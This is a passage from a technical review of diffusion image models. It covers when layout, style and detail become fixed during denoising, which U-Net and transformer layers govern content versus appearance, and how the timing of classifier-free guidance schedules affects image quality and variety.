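LPIPS measures how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. Object placement responded well only to early edits. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, middle ones changed the style but kept the arrangement, and final ones altered only small details of texture. The paper's running text swaps the early and final success rates for style, so the figures here follow its table. These rates understate the differences between stages, because a random change would raise the similarity about half the time. The average rise in similarity was three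 times as large in the middle stage as in either of the others.

During the middle stage, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top-left quarter of a picture. The book stayed where it was, but a teacup in that quarter turned into a book. So in at least some places, an object's identity could still change after the scene's layout had settled.

The comparison between stages isn't entirely fair. The early placement edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones. Stronger middle edits might have moved more objects, although the ones used already distorted the image. For style, Tinaz and colleagues chose the features by looking at images from the middle step, then found counterparts for the other stages by matching words. Early features also had looser meanings, so an early "cartoon" feature may have been less effective for controlling cartoon style. However, they varied the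 strength of the cartoon edit, and no strength produced a consistent cartoon look early on.

### Reading the predicted clean image

It is much easier to watch the predicted clean image than to intervene. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, decoded it at every step in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, and measured its CLIP similarity to the prompt. Similarity rose steeply over roughly the first 10% to 20% of denoising and then levelled off. They located the bend by fitting a smooth curve $s(p)$, where $p$ is progress, and finding the point of greatest curvature:

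$$\kappa(p) = \frac{|s''(p)|}{\left(1+s'(p)^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

The bend came at progress 0.11 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.21 in FLUX.2-dev and 0.14 in Qwen-Image-2512. The decoded images already showed the main layout by then. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) uses the same kind of score to divide a generation into stages while it runs, and starts the late stage when the score stops changing between steps.

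The position of the bend depends partly on the units of similarity. Suppose similarity follows $s(p) = 0.2\,(1-e^{-p/0.05})$, which climbs quickly to 0.2 and flattens, with its greatest curvature at $p = 0.09$. If the same scores run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the greatest curvature moves to $p = 0.32$, even though the images are the same. The three models may well stay in the same order when the units change, but the exact positions of the bends shouldn't be used as cut-offs.

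Yu and Lu used the bend to decide when to add randomness during training. Their reinforcement learning method adds randomness during sampling so that the model can try variations, and they restrict it to two consecutive steps before the bend. The resulting models followed complex prompts better than models trained with an existing method, Flow-GRPO. But Flow-GRPO used the same window in their comparison, so the result doesn't show that the bend is the right place to stop adding randomness.

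The predicted clean image is an average over many possible images, and the bend marks when that average becomes recognisable. The network can hold usable information before then, since Tinaz and colleagues could predict a rough layout from the first step. The image can also remain changeable long after the bend. Görgün and colleagues could still add accessories almost halfway through a generation in Stable Diffusion 3.5, well after the bend that Yu and Lu found in the large version of that model.

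A single similarity score also combines everything in the prompt. To separate its parts, Yu and Lu generated 64 images for each of ten difficult prompts in FLUX.2-dev. At steps 3, 7, 14 and 21, they compared attention-head activity between images that met a requirement and images that didn't. Differences were largest at step 3 for spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, and at step 7 for counts. Attributes were broadly distinguishable from step 7 onwards. This supports the view that layout comes first, but they didn't alter the activations, so the results don't show how late any of these features can be changed.

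### Why the methods disagree about style

In prompt-switching experiments by Görgün and colleagues, style was among the first features to become fixed. Tinaz and colleagues found that style responded best to edits in the middle stage. In *Not All Steps Matter*, Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026) found that the trace a concept leaves in cross-attention lasts longest for styles, which places style last.

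"Early" and "middle" can refer to nearly the same point in generation. In SDXL, Görgün and colleagues could no longer change the style of a bowl of fruit after about progress 0.5, though they could change the style of a kitchen interior until later. The middle stage of Tinaz and colleagues begins at 0.4, so a style edit that starts there may still work. The two groups also define success differently. Görgün and colleagues require a vision-language model to accept the whole image as, say, a sketch, whereas Tinaz and colleagues count any rise in similarity after an activation edit. The second standard is easier to meet, since making a half-finished photograph look cartoonish is easier than turning it into a convincing drawing.

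The two experiments also differ in how long the intervention lasts. A switched prompt stays in place until the end, while an early activation edit stops at progress 0.4 and the original prompt guides the rest of the run. The later steps may have erased the style, but the removal tests with prompts suggest otherwise, because a concept often survived after it was dropped from the prompt early. If styles behave like other concepts, the early edits probably failed because the features were poor, and their failure is little evidence about when style is fixed.

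The attention result shows that style words keep changing what the cross-attention layers pass on, but it doesn't measure success. These changes could easily continue after the style has settled, because the network still has to produce brush strokes or pencil lines in that style. No experiment has varied the method while keeping the model, the styles and the test of success the same, so nobody can say exactly how much each of these differences contributes.

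### Predictable, changeable and still processed

The disagreement over style comes from treating three properties of a feature as one. A feature is predictable at a given step if someone can infer it from the partial image or the activations. It is changeable if an intervention starting at that step can still alter it in the finished image. It is still being processed if the prompt still affects the network's computations about it.

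A feature of an image can be predictable before it is fixed. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole image, including its finest texture. Everything is therefore predictable in principle before the first step, yet a new prompt at that point can change almost anything. The layout predictions of Tinaz and colleagues show how much of this information a fairly simple method can extract, but not that the layout is fixed, and the same researchers successfully moved objects during the early stage.

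The two-cluster example from the previous section gives values for all three quantities. The sampler is deterministic, the clusters are at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with $\lVert\mu\rVert = 100$, and the images are headed for the wrong cluster. The third column gives the share of these images that a push of size 1 sends to the right cluster. The last column gives the shift in the predicted clean image when the model is told that the right cluster is wanted, starting from an image at the centre of the wrong cluster. This shift is a share of the distance between the clusters.

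| Moment | Final cluster predictable | Outcome changed by a push | Shift in the predicted clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of generation | 100% | 68% | 50% |
| Noising time $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 100% | 48% | 88% |
| One unit later in generation | 100% | 4% | over 99% |

The outcome is perfectly predictable throughout, because no image switches clusters. The label's effect on the prediction grows as the image moves further into the wrong cluster, while the push becomes almost useless. A large effect on the model's prediction can therefore mean that the partial image conflicts strongly with the request and that a small correction comes too late.

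The timing of processing also depends on what one measures. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted clean image with a target image and traced the error back to a word in the prompt. In large models they did this only at the highest noise level, partly to save computation and partly because they hold that the model uses the prompt mostly at the start of sampling. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a class label changed the prediction of DiT-XL most at about 80% of the way through. The choice of units alone can also change the result. By the DDIM formula, a change in the predicted noise shifts the predicted clean image by $\sigma$ times as much. On the SDXL schedule, a change of 0.01 in the predicted noise shifts the predicted clean image by 0.146 at the first step, but by only 0.0003 at the last step before the noise reaches zero.

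Someone choosing an intervention window needs to know what their planned intervention can still change. Predictability matters more for monitoring, such as deciding whether to stop a run that is heading towards an unwanted image. Signs of processing can suggest which steps to test, but they can't replace the test.

Prompt switching can measure both ends of a window. Adding a concept to the prompt at later and later steps shows the latest point at which it can still enter the image. Dropping it at earlier and earlier steps shows how soon it can leave the prompt and still appear in the image. Removal stops working sooner than insertion, so even if a concept can still enter the image at progress 0.5, a safeguard may not be able to wait until then to remove it.

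## Which layers carry content and which carry appearance

Tinaz and colleagues always edited the middle block of the U-Net, whether they were moving an object or changing a style. The best place to edit depends on the architecture. A U-Net handles coarse and fine structure on grids of different sizes, so a layer's grid size gives a reasonable first guess about what it does. The layers of a diffusion transformer all work on the same grid, so researchers have had to find their roles by experiment.

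### Coarse and fine layers in U-Nets

In Stable Diffusion 1, each position in the middle block covers a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a 512-by-512 image. That is suitable for objects and their arrangement but too coarse to place individual brush strokes. In 2023, Kwon, Jeong and Uh found directions in this block's activations that edit attributes of the image. Tinaz and colleagues chose the block because edits there had already worked.

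Another approach, P+ (2023), gives each cross-attention layer of the U-Net its own prompt. Prompts for the coarse-grid layers mostly changed shapes, while prompts for the fine-grid layers mostly changed colours and textures.

Researchers also use activation patching, described in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026). They run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the image changes accordingly. Basu and colleagues brought causal tests of this kind to U-Nets. According to the same review, this work found that cross-attention layers bring in the content of the prompt, while self-attention layers, in which image positions attend to one another, have more to do with spatial layout. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a concept such as an artistic style depends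 on only a small subset of a U-Net's layers.

### Ranking layers by their response to style

*Conditional Balance* (Cohen, Nir and Shamir, 2025) ranks all 70 self-attention layers of SDXL. It builds on StyleAligned, a method that generates a reference image in the wanted style alongside the new image. In every self-attention layer, StyleAligned shifts and rescales the new image's features to match the reference's. Doing this in all 70 layers often produced images that strayed from the prompt and had visible flaws.

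To find the layers that respond most to style, they generated 50 images of one object, five in each of ten styles, all following the same outline. For every layer and step, they summarised each image by the means and standard deviations of its attention features, and measured the distances between these summaries. The layer's score is

$$G = \frac{D_{\text{in}}}{D_{\text{out}}}$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the average distance between images in the same style and $D_{\text{out}}$ the average distance between images in different styles. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, $G$ is 0.4. A low score means that the images group by style in that layer, and a score near 1 means that the layer hardly separates the styles. Cohen and colleagues repeated the analysis with five objects and dropped the best and worst scores before averaging.

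The scores for style depended little on the step. In most cases, applying the reference style to the 30 top-ranked layers gave the best results. A low $G$ shows only that style can be read from a layer, but the researchers also compared their ranking with randomly chosen layers. With random layers, style weakened roughly in proportion to the number removed. Using the top-ranked layers preserved much more of the style without losing the content, so in this case reading the activations helped to predict where an intervention would work.

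They also studied ControlNet, an add-on network that makes an image follow a map of edges. Withholding the map from layers in the up blocks allowed an artist's characteristic contours to reappear, while the middle layers kept the overall structure aligned with the map. This fits the P+ result, which also links coarse layers to arrangement and fine layers to appearance.

### Leakage through skip connections

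Tinaz and colleagues found much less specialisation. They could predict a picture's layout from each of the three blocks they examined, one in the down path, one in the middle and one in the up path. The up block gave the most accurate predictions and the middle block the least accurate. They attributed the middle block's lower accuracy to its coarse grid. Even so, they successfully moved objects by editing the middle block. They didn't compare this with editing the other two, so the best place to edit remains unknown.

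The layout is harder to edit because it is stored in several places. After an edit to the middle block, the skip connections still carry features that hold the old layout, and the up path can rebuild the old image from them.

Tinaz and colleagues suspect that this leakage is why their placement edits had to be so strong. They also suggest that classifier-free guidance weakens the edit because it uses an unedited prediction made without the prompt. This second explanation is doubtful, at least within a single step, because guidance multiplies any change in the prompted prediction by the guidance weight. Tinaz and colleagues didn't isolate either effect. Still, the leakage shows why being able to read information from a layer is poor evidence that editing the layer will control the image. When the network copies information more widely, the information is easier to read, but each copy has less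 effect on the image.

### Finding vital layers in transformers

Diffusion transformers have no skip connections of this kind. Each layer adds its output to a running total,

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

so a researcher can skip layer $\ell$ by leaving out $f_\ell$. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, did this for each of the 57 layers of FLUX.1-dev in turn. They generated 64 images from different prompts with the full model, generated them again without the layer, and compared the results using DINOv2, a network that measures visual similarity. A layer's vitality is 1 minus the average similarity, so an average of 0.85 gives a vitality of 0.15.

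Avrahami and colleagues called the ten layers with the largest effect vital. Counting from 0, these are layers 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56, which are spread over nearly the whole depth of the network. Skipping layer 0 produced noise, skipping layer 18 changed the structure of the scene and the identity of its subject, and skipping layer 56 altered texture and fine detail. Skipping layers 5 or 52, which aren't on the list, changed little. When they repeated the ranking with three other similarity measures, eight of the ten layers ranked among the highest every time. In Stable Diffusion 3, the vital layers were 0, 7, 8 and 9.

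They then used the list to edit images. Their method generates the original and the edited image in parallel from the same noise, and copies the original's attention keys and values into the edited one only in vital layers. Copying in every layer made the model reproduce the original and ignore the new prompt, while copying only in the other layers preserved too little of the original. Dropping two of the ten layers from the list made almost no difference, but dropping more caused unwanted changes in faces and backgrounds.

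Skipping a layer shows whether the model depends on it, but not what information the layer holds. Skipping layers one at a time can also make a layer look unimportant when other layers can replace it. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that individual blocks in the first part of a multimodal diffusion transformer were interchangeable, but that disturbing many of them together produced plausible images that no longer followed the prompt.

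In *FreeFlux*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each attention layer of FLUX finds information by its position in the image or by its content. FLUX marks each image token's position in the attention queries and keys. The researchers removed or shifted the marks on the keys in one layer at a time and compared the results with 250 normal images. Layer 2 depended most on position, and shifting its marks left stripes across the picture. Layer 0 depended least on position, and changing its marks hardly altered the images. Neither the position-dependent layers nor the content-dependent layers clustered at a particular depth.

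An unchanged image could also mean that the layer does nothing, so this test needs a second one to rule that out. In the skipping experiment, the model produced noise without layer 0, so that layer is essential but makes little use of position. Layer 2 has a large effect on the image, but Avrahami and colleagues found that they could leave it out of the set of vital layers they use for editing.

### Where the prompt takes effect in FLUX

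The first 19 layers of FLUX.1 are double-stream blocks, which use separate weights for text and image tokens but compute attention over both together. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (*SplitFlux*, 2025) tested which blocks the prompt acts through. They ran the model on two prompts and recorded the text tokens at each block. They then generated an image from the first prompt, but in a chosen range of blocks they replaced its text tokens with those from the second. The two prompts differed in the object for one set of 100 images, and in the object's colour for another set of 100. The table combines their results with those of the skipping tests and numbers all layers from 0.

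| Layers | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Avrahami and colleagues skipped it | Noise |
| 0–18 (double-stream) | Yang and colleagues swapped the prompt | New object 0%, new colour 0% |
| 18 | Avrahami and colleagues skipped it | Different structure and identity |
| 19–28 | Yang and colleagues swapped the prompt | New object 100%, new colour 0% |
| 29–56 | Yang and colleagues swapped the prompt | New object 0%, new colour 95% |
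| 56 | Avrahami and colleagues skipped it | Different texture and fine detail |

This is the cleanest evidence that content comes before appearance in a transformer's layers, and it supports a claim about control because it comes from an intervention. Yang and colleagues say the later blocks govern style, but they tested colour, which can change without turning a picture into a sketch or a watercolour. They also found that the boundary blurred when they fine-tuned the model. When they trained adapters (small trainable additions to the weights) on one image and loaded only those for layers 19 to 28, the results often lost the subject's identity or structure. Adding the adapters for the next three layers restored the subject but brought in more and more of the image's style.

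The zeros for the double-stream blocks are harder to explain, because other tests show that these blocks affect content. Skipping layer 18, the last of them, changes the subject, and disturbing many of them together makes the image drift from the prompt. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) also removed a cat from most images by suppressing features in these blocks' text stream. The likely reason for the zeros is that the test by Yang and colleagues gave the single-stream blocks the original prompt's tokens again, so the swapped text didn't last, whereas a change inside the text stream carries on into every later block. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* similarly concludes that the double-stream blocks prepare the text and the single-stream blocks transfer it to the image.

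Transformers can leak information past an edit too. An edit at one layer fails if later layers still receive an unedited copy of the same information, through either a skip connection or the text tokens.

### Layer roles differ between concepts and models

Zarei and colleagues looked for the blocks behind particular concepts in three transformers: PixArt-alpha, FLUX and SANA. They measured how much each word of the prompt adds to the image tokens in each block. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, the contribution is

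$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o} \right\rVert$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, $a$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the token's value vector and $W_o$ is the head's output matrix. A word can attract a lot of attention and still add little if its value vector is small, so this is more informative than the attention weights alone.

They then tested the blocks with the highest contributions by giving them a neutral prompt. For "the Batman walking through a desert", those blocks received "a character walking through a desert" and the rest kept the original. In PixArt-alpha, which has 28 blocks, changing the prompt in four was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, the same test removed copyrighted characters, places and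 celebrities much more effectively than animals, so knowledge of animals is probably spread across more blocks.

Zarei and colleagues also compared their measure with a search of every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-alpha. The best run lowered a style similarity score by 0.081, while the six blocks with the highest contributions lowered it by 0.070. Their method could have picked any six blocks, so it was useful but missed a stronger set. It was also about 28 times as fast as the search. Fine-tuning only five selected blocks removed artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, used roughly 30% less memory and did less harm to related styles.

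A list of layers from one model doesn't apply to another. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* reports that knowledge is concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-alpha. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), which weakens one component of a block's activations to make images more varied, found that the effect depends on the block in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but that the links between blocks and attributes differ between the two models. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that layer 9 was especially good for locating objects in both Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, while layers 12 and 17 stood out in FLUX.1-dev. Some layers may therefore have the same role in related models.

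FLUX.2 continues the trend towards appearance in later blocks. *Flat Features, Detailed Images?* (2026) measured how evenly activity spreads over the channels of each image token. Asking for more detail made the activity more even, and did so much more consistently in the 24 single-stream blocks than in the eight double-stream blocks before them. This result comes from reading activations, so it suggests where to try a detail edit but doesn't show that one would work there. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) points out that text and image tokens share attention throughout FLUX.2, so there is no obvious single layer to edit.

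### The same layer at different noise levels

Most of these experiments changed a layer at every step, so their results describe its total effect over a whole generation. But a layer can do different work at different noise levels. In FLUX, the time label reaches the second half of each double-stream block as a scale $s$, a shift $b$ and a gate $g$:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + g(t)\odot F\big(s(t)\odot \text{norm}(x_{\text{before}}) + b(t)\big)$$

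Here $F$ is a small network with fixed weights, "norm" standardises its input, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The scale and shift change which patterns $F$ responds to, and a gate near zero nearly removes its contribution. The partial image also changes at each step, so $F$ would receive different inputs even if the scale, shift and gate stayed the same.

Mazur and colleagues measured the effect in FLUX.1-schnell, run for four steps. They trained sparse networks to imitate $F$ in each block. For the text stream, imitators that didn't receive the noise level had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. At each step, they then traced the activation of 20 chosen image features back to text or image tokens. They repeated this on two other models at matching noise levels.

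| Model | Share traced to image tokens, first step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 10.1% | 94.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 22.1% | 93.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 8.5% | 63.9% |

In the early steps, the features in these layers depend almost entirely on the prompt. By the last steps, they depend mainly on the partial image, though in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the prompt still accounts for over a third of the influence. The shift varies by layer. In FLUX.1-schnell, layers 0, 1 and 4 to 7 supply most of the late connections from the image, while layers 2 and 3 supply almost none at any step.

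Tracing accounts for single features rather than whole images, and the active features it identified explained only 46% of what drove an image feature. The intervention provides stronger evidence. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them in the same layers during the last two steps never removed it. By then the cat was in the partial image, and the text features had little influence left. Editing the image features might still have worked, so this result shows when suppressing the text features stops working, not the latest point at which a cat can be removed.

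Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their ranking of SDXL layers by how well they distinguish styles hardly changed from step to step. The two findings are compatible because a layer can remain the best place to distinguish styles throughout generation while the effect of editing it rises and falls.

In *Realiz3D*, Sobol, Sohn and colleagues (2026) choose layers and steps together. They train a transformer to make photorealistic images that follow a given 3D shape and viewpoint, although only their synthetic training images come with that information. When they train on photographs, they freeze a varying number of early blocks so that the photographs mainly affect the later ones. During sampling, selected early layers and steps run in a "synthetic" mode that follows the shape closely, and the rest run in a "real" mode. They assume that early layers and early steps determine structure,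 and they tune the cut-offs for the model.

### Models with separate parts

Some designers assign different ranges of noise to separate networks before training. eDiff-I, from 2022, does this. Wan 2.2, a family of video models that Alibaba released in 2025, includes versions with one network for high noise and another for low noise. Someone can therefore fine-tune only the high-noise network, which runs the early steps, and leave the network for the late steps unchanged.

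*SeFi-Image* (2026) keeps a single transformer but splits the latent in two. A semantic latent, compressed from the features of DINOv2, holds objects, layout and scene structure. A texture latent comes from an ordinary image autoencoder. The transformer denoises both, with the semantic latent slightly ahead. If $t_s$ and $t_z$ are the progress of the semantic and texture latents, then

$$t_z = \max(0,\; t_s - \Delta t)$$

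until the semantic latent is finished, after which the texture latent catches up. Generation therefore begins with a phase in which only the semantic latent changes and ends with one in which only the texture latent does. The lead $\Delta t$ was 0.2 in the first stages of training and 0.1 at higher resolutions, and the developers kept 0.1 in a version that takes four steps. At 0.1, each of the single-latent phases takes up about 9% of the schedule, and the model works on both latents for the remaining 82%.

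In tests on 50 million images, models with this scheme learned faster and followed prompts better than models without it. A 2-billion-parameter model with the scheme also beat a 4-billion-parameter model without it. But the comparison removed the whole scheme, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the semantic latent's head start and how much from having a semantic latent at all.

The split between semantic and texture latents does not fully separate content from appearance. The decoder builds the final image from the texture latent alone, so that latent must also contain the objects and layout. An edit to the semantic latent can only work if the transformer transfers it to the texture latent, which is less likely once the texture latent has mostly formed.

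## Strengthening the prompt at some noise levels and not others

Classifier-free guidance corrects the model's prediction after all the layers have run, so users choose its weight and the steps at which to apply it, but not a layer. Most samplers use the same weight throughout. In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that this removes much of the variety from a model's samples, and that guidance works better when it starts after the first steps and stops before the last ones. Later papers also vary the weight during sampling, but they disagree about whether guidance should be weak or strong at the start.

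### The limited guidance interval

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues made the weight depend on the noise level $\sigma$:

$$w(\sigma) = \begin{cases} w & \text{if } \sigma_{\text{lo}} < \sigma \le \sigma_{\text{hi}} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Outside the interval, where the weight is 1, the sampler uses the prompted prediction as it is and skips the pass without the prompt. Guiding only half the steps therefore saves a quarter of the passes.

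They illustrated the problem with data on a line, where the prompt allows two separate clusters of outcomes. They calculated the predictions exactly, so a trained network's errors did not affect the result. With a weight of 6 at every noise level, guidance pushed the samples far outside the range of the data early on, and one of the two clusters ended up with almost no samples. Turning guidance off at high noise restored that cluster, and turning it off at low noise as well made little difference.

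For real models they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier turns every image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in the mean and spread of those features. For a single feature, the score is

$$(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. If the means agree but the real images have a spread of 1 and the generated ones 0.8, the score is 0.04. Lower is better. Unrealistic images and a lack of variety both raise FID, which doesn't distinguish between them. It also ignores whether an image matches its own prompt.

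On ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, the interval improved all three models they tried:

| Model | FID, constant weight | FID, limited interval | Best interval | Weight, constant / interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2, small | 2.23 | 1.68 | 0.28 to 2.90 | 1.4 / 2.1 |
| EDM2, largest | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.19 to 1.61 | 1.2 / 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 1.5 / 2.5 |

The largest model needed guidance at only 6 of its 32 steps, from progress 0.53 to 0.72. When the EDM2 models were scored with DINOv2 features, most of the gain came from covering more of the range of real images, and the realism of the generated images changed little. Halving or doubling the number of steps didn't change the small model's best interval, which is a good reason to describe the interval by noise level.

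The record FID of 1.40 was beaten later in 2024, when Karras and colleagues reached 1.25 by guiding the model away from a weaker version of itself instead of from its prediction without the prompt. The interval has done better against other schedules for ordinary guidance. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) let an algorithm choose the weight at each step and reached 1.45 on the same benchmark, compared with 1.40 for the interval and 1.83 for the best constant weight.

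For SDXL, which takes text prompts, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the limits by eye. They applied a guidance weight of 16 between noise levels 5.42 and 0.28 (progress 0.31 to 0.81 on their schedule). Starting guidance earlier simplified the layout and oversaturated the colours, while starting it much later made the picture convoluted. The stopping point mattered much less.

### Why early guidance reduces variety

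Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MAMBO-G*, explain what is special about the first step. With only noise to go on, the model predicts the average of all images that fit the prompt, or of all images if it has no prompt. The correction is the difference between the two averages,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid \text{prompt}] - \mathbb{E}[x_0]$$

and doesn't depend on the noise. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the corrections for different starting noises pointed in almost exactly the same direction at the first step. They diverged quickly once the run was about a fifth of the way along the model's time scale.

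Suppose 70% of the images that fit a prompt lie at +1 and 30% at −1, and the average of all images is 0. The average for the prompt is then 0.4. With a guidance weight of 7.5, the first predicted clean image is 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.0, far beyond either cluster. Guidance pushes every sample in the positive direction, including those that would have ended at −1 without it.

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analysed this situation for prompts that allow several clusters. It proved that, however high the guidance weight, some partial images midway through generation still lead to the smaller cluster. That cluster nevertheless loses samples because early guidance has already moved them elsewhere, which reduces the variety in kinds of picture. Late guidance pulls samples within a cluster closer together, so their details vary less. The proofs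 rely on the drastic simplification that all images together form a single round Gaussian.

Their experiments support this mechanism. For a prompt about a clean bathroom, strong early guidance produced mostly similar layouts with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied rooms. To test late guidance, they made small random changes to one partial image midway through generation and finished each version. The results differed by a mean squared error of 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 with weak guidance throughout. These examples come from single prompts, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

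Zhu and colleagues reduce the weight whenever the correction is large compared with the prediction without the prompt. If $r$ is the ratio of their sizes, the weight is

$$w(r) = 1 + (w_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-\alpha r}$$

With their default settings, $w_{\max} = 10$ and $\alpha = 8$, the weight is 5.0 at $r = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $r = 0.3$. The ratio is highest at the start, so the method mostly weakens early guidance. They tested the method on Qwen-Image with 10 steps, using ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer for a prompt. A constant weight scored 0.12 and their method scored 1.08. Giving every image the method's average weight at each step scored 0.83, so about three quarters of the gain came from timing alone.

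The small number of steps probably matters a lot here. With 10 evenly spaced steps, the first correction moves the partial image four times as far before the model runs again as it does with 40. Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with a limited interval, but that interval left out only the first and last 10% of steps, so it was much wider than the one Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend.

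### The case for a strong start

Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, recommend guiding strongly at the start and weakly later. Their argument treats the model's velocity as a flow that moves probability around without creating or destroying any. Adding a correction $g$ to this flow leaves the distribution of partial images $p_t$ unchanged only if

$$\nabla\cdot g + g^{\top}\nabla\log p_t = 0$$

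The first term measures how much the correction spreads samples out or squeezes them together. The second measures how much it moves them towards more or less probable images. Guidance has to change the distribution to have any effect, but Esmati and colleagues argue that large violations produce artefacts. With the noise at $t = 0$ and the image at $t = 1$, they show that the size of the first term is

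$$|\nabla\cdot g| = \frac{t}{(1-t)^3}\,|\Delta_t|$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the model's remaining uncertainty about the image without the prompt and with it. The fraction is 4 at $t = 0.5$ and 900 at $t = 0.9$, so the term grows sharply unless $\Delta_t$ shrinks fast enough to compensate. In their measurements it stayed small for most of the run and rose steeply in the last few steps.

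This is an argument against strong late guidance. The case for a strong start rests on their further claim that early guidance helps to establish the picture's overall structure. Their schedule is

$$w(t) = \max\big(w_{\min},\; w_{\text{ref}}(1-t)^4\big)$$

with $w_{\min} = 4$ for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. They also nearly remove the part of the correction that moves samples directly towards more or less probable images. At a reference weight of 7, the method improved FID from 32.6 to 30.4 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 35.6 to 32.2 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In a separate comparison, removing that part of the correction lowered FID only from 38.8 to 37.9, and adding the schedule brought it down to 32.0.

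But the strong start is brief. From a reference weight of 7, the schedule reaches its minimum of 4 by $t = 0.13$ and averages about 4.2. From 15, it reaches 4 by $t = 0.28$ and averages about 5.3. Much of the improvement over a constant 15 could therefore come from using less guidance overall. The comparison doesn't show that a strong start works better than a weak one with the same average weight.

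Their other test conflicts more directly with the limited interval. They tried to tune an interval for Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and found that turning guidance off near the start consistently made the images much worse. With the best upper limit, only the first of 40 steps was unguided. They give no scores for the settings that did worse, so it is hard to judge how much worse the images were. They also tuned on images only 256 pixels a side, and the effect might differ at full size.

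Leaving the first step unguided made little difference. Across the three models and two weights for each, FID changed by between −1.7 and +1.0 compared with constant guidance. The first correction may be crude, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but it seems to do little damage by itself in a 40-step run. This fits Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' finding that switching guidance on or off at a single step consistently underestimates the harm, which builds up over several consecutive steps.

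### Other ways to strengthen a prompt

The best time also depends on how the correction works. Grimal, Le Borgne and Ferret (2025), in *Text-to-Image Alignment in Denoising-Based Models through Step Selection*, pause generation at one step and adjust the partial image itself. They make 50 small changes that strengthen the cross-attention for the object in the prompt that has the least, and reduce the overlap between objects. An earlier method, InitNO, optimises the starting noise in a similar way, but Grimal and colleagues argue that pure noise contains too little signal for this to work well.

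They tried every second step up to step 24 of a 50-step run in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and step 8 worked best. With step 8, an automatic check found both requested objects in 65.8% of images, compared with 62.1% for InitNO and 45.4% for the unmodified model. For prompts with three objects, the figures were 23.1%, 14.2% and 8.4%. InitNO differs in more than timing, so the comparison between steps is better evidence about timing.

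When they followed the adjustment with a lighter correction at each step up to step 25, the best time for the adjustment moved earlier, to step 2. Their sampler adds fresh noise at every step, and they suggest that an isolated early change has to be strong enough to survive it. The two-cluster example predicts the same for a single push made before the critical window.

Step 8 is a noise level of about 5.6 on this model's schedule, close to the 5.42 at which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues turned guidance on in SDXL, but the reasons for waiting differ. An attention-based correction has too little information to use at the start, while classifier-free guidance already has a clear direction, but one that is nearly the same for every image.

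*Follow the Mean* (Curvo, Zhdanov and colleagues, 2026) steers FLUX.2-klein with example images instead of a stronger prompt. At each step, the method moves the predicted clean image towards a weighted average of the examples, giving more weight to those closest to the partial image. The paper compares three schedules over time $t$, which reaches 1 when the image is finished. All three have the same peak strength $\gamma_0$ and stop at $t = 0.85$. One is constant, one decays as $\gamma_0(1-t)^2$, and one follows the bell-shaped curve $4\gamma_0\,t(1-t)$.

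In a comparison by eye on two prompts, the decaying schedule gave the cleanest results. The constant schedule oversaturated colours and distorted shapes above a strength of about 1. The bell-shaped schedule remained stable but needed slightly more strength to transfer the wanted feature. These results are consistent with Esmati and colleagues' view that late guidance should be weak. They are weaker evidence about how strong early guidance should be, since the bell-shaped schedule also worked despite starting at zero.

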